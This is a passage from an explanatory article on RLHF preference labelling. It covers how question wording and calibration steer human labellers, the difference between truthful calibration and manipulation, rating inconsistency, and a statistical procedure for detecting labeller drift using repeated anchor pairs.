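In the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to encourage them to judge paths by change in expected return. The group's choices instead became significantly more consistent with regret. The researchers had chosen their wordings for the ordinary game by voting among themselves. These results suggest that developers should test a question on labellers before relying on it.

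All of the training and rewording results come from groups of nine or ten people. Each person made about 50 choices, but the significance tests treat every choice as independent, so one or two unusual labellers could affect the results more than the p-values reflect. In the first training experiment, the researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

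The experiments tested whether people could be led to take into account or ignore what happens after a clip. They didn't involve a learner that improved, so they don't show that a well-chosen question would stop people from comparing this month's model with last month's.

### Telling labellers what the learner can do

For tasks with many steps, a labeller also needs some idea of how the learner will continue. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* recommends two ways to make that idea more accurate. The first is to tell labellers about the learner's known limits, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle. This works only if labellers understand what the limits imply. The second is to alternate labelling with training, and show labellers the latest policy's behaviour before each round of labelling.

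The priming study supports the idea that a video can change confident preferences, but its videos showed either faultless driving or a crash. It didn't test whether an accurate picture of the learner leads to better labels or a better policy.

Showing labellers the learner's current behaviour also encourages them to judge by what it can do now, which makes their labels more likely to change as it improves. Under the paper's theory, they should judge by what it will do after training. The team could add a forecast of the learner's progress, but the forecast might be wrong. The team should at least record what each labeller saw.

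Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation by whether the examples shown to labellers represent how the learner really behaves. A developer can calibrate labellers by showing them an unfiltered sample from the current policy, but hiding the crashes to get more votes for fast driving is manipulation.

A small random sample can mislead people even when nobody intends to manipulate them. If a car crashes on one trip in 50, ten random clips will contain no crash about 82% of the time, and a labeller would need to watch about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing one. It would be more practical to show a few random clips, state the crash rate, and add a clip of a crash clearly marked as rare.

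### Can steering labellers change what the labels measure?

If a developer tells people how to judge, the labels may reflect the instructions more than what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aim to change only how people turn their underlying reward function into a choice, not the reward function itself. They also argue that their methods did more than help people understand the rewards. If better understanding were the only effect, one group's choices should have been the easiest to predict under both models. Instead, each model best predicted the choices of the group that had been steered towards it.

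This reply is convincing for the delivery game, where the researchers assigned the rewards, but it is untested for people judging by their own values. Participants may also follow a rule they only partly accept. In the space game, partial return predicted 86% of the choices made by people trained on it, although they rated their agreement with the rule at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 6.6 for regret.

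Labellers who follow a rule they don't fully share can still produce useful labels if the algorithm interprets them by the same rule. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, labels based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, while labels based on regret show that buying a ticket is a bad decision. A team could collect both kinds, as long as it kept them separate. Leaving something out of a question is riskier when no other label covers it. For example, if labellers judge medical advice only by its immediate effect, the reward model may never learn that a comforting answer can do harm later.

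There may be no neutral question to fall back on. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research and partly content moderation. Companies tell raters in advance what counts as good, combine their answers, and use the result to decide what a model may say. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw on this argument to describe preference labels as survey measurements rather than observations of stable preferences. (Serena Booth co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support for this view.)

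Seen this way, "Which path do you prefer?" is also an instruction that lets each labeller choose a standard without telling anyone. Every question affects the answers, which weakens the objection to steering but doesn't justify every kind of it. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that current practice falls short of survey standards, including those for whether questions measure what they are meant to, and that companies disclose too little for outsiders to assess the results. Publishing the exact question and instructions would at least let others see how a company had steered its labellers.

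People may sometimes have no settled preference to steer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots. In 20% of pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

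Consistent answers can be misleading too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question to either labeller would not reveal the difference, so the instructions need to define the word.

### A procedure for one round of labelling

A team training a coding agent could ask people, "Which edit is the better next step, if the agent continues about as well as in the examples you have just seen?" For complete answers, which have no later steps, it could ask which answer better meets a written list of criteria.

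Both options in a comparison should start from the same prompt or program state. For each label, the team should store the date, the labeller, the policy version that produced each option, the exact question, and any examples the labeller saw. The version number alone isn't enough, because two people may have different ideas of what the same version can do.

The team should also set aside a fixed group of anchor items for the same labellers to judge again in later rounds. These should look like ordinary items and stay out of the training data.

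| Step | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| State the standard in the question | One rewording moved choices towards partial return, but others did not work as intended | A clear question can keep people's standard steady for months |
| Compare options from the same prompt or state | A shared baseline cancels mathematically, and Chatbot Arena voters kept choosing the stronger model about equally often in 2024 while rejecting more answers | Labellers apply the same baseline to both options |
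| Store the policy version and date | Policy records helped in robot simulations with synthetic labels | These records will help explain changes in people's labels |
| Repeat anchor items | Repeated ratings have revealed large inconsistencies | A small set of anchors can reveal a moving standard in comparisons |
| Test for drift | The statistics are standard | The noise level and threshold below suit a real project |

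Apparently no one has tested the whole procedure, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that repeating even a small set of items can help. They accept that repeating every item would cost too much.

### Checking for drift after three months

The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, warns that preferences drift both during and after labelling. To check for this, a team could have its labellers judge the same 200 pairs at the start, after a week, and after three months. The one-week repeat would show how often people change their answers when little else has changed.

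If someone picks the better option with probability p each time, they give the same answer twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of two points gives p = 0.88, so the expected agreement is 79%, or 158 of the 200 pairs. This figure is assumed for the example, since there seems to be no published rate at which RLHF labellers give the same answer when they repeat a comparison. It is close to the rate in the study of writing style, where the two annotators kept their labels on 80% of hidden repeats, but they were marking single items, not comparing pairs.

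Suppose agreement with the original labels is 158 after a week. It could be lower after three months just by chance. A pair affects the difference between the two counts only if its one-week and three-month labels differ, which noise alone causes 21% of the time. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore

√(200 × 0.21) ≈ 6.5 pairs

A drop in agreement of 12 or more pairs would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so the team should treat agreement on 146 or fewer of the 200 pairs as a shift. If people's preferences had truly reversed on 20 pairs, the team would detect the shift about half the time, rising to about 95% of the time with 40 reversals.

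People may remember their answers after a week but not after three months, which would lower the later agreement without any change in standards. The direction of the changes helps to rule this out. Suppose every anchor pair contrasts a cautious edit with an ambitious one. Noise should change about 42 labels between the start and the third month, roughly half in each direction. If 28 changed towards the ambitious edit and only 14 towards the cautious one, the imbalance would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.05). It could mean that labellers had come to trust the agent with harder work.

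Comparisons of complete answers can pass both tests even when people have become much stricter, because judging both answers more strictly by the same amount doesn't change which one they prefer. The team should therefore also ask people whether both answers are unacceptable. If these rejections rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, as on Chatbot Arena, there would be about 10 more among the 200 pairs after three months. If 30 judgements would change by chance anyway, 15 in each direction, there would be about 25 changes towards rejection and 15 away from it, which is still compatible with chance (p ≈ 0.15). After six months there would be about 35 towards and 15 away, which is not (p < 0.01). A team that finds no change after three months should keep checking.

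If the check finds a shift, the team should read the pairs whose labels changed and ask the labellers why before correcting anything. The new labels are better than the old ones if the labellers have noticed a real fault. But if they simply expect more than before, they may need a clearer question, and the team should keep their old and new ratings separate.

Dropping everyone who changes their answers could introduce a new bias. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.
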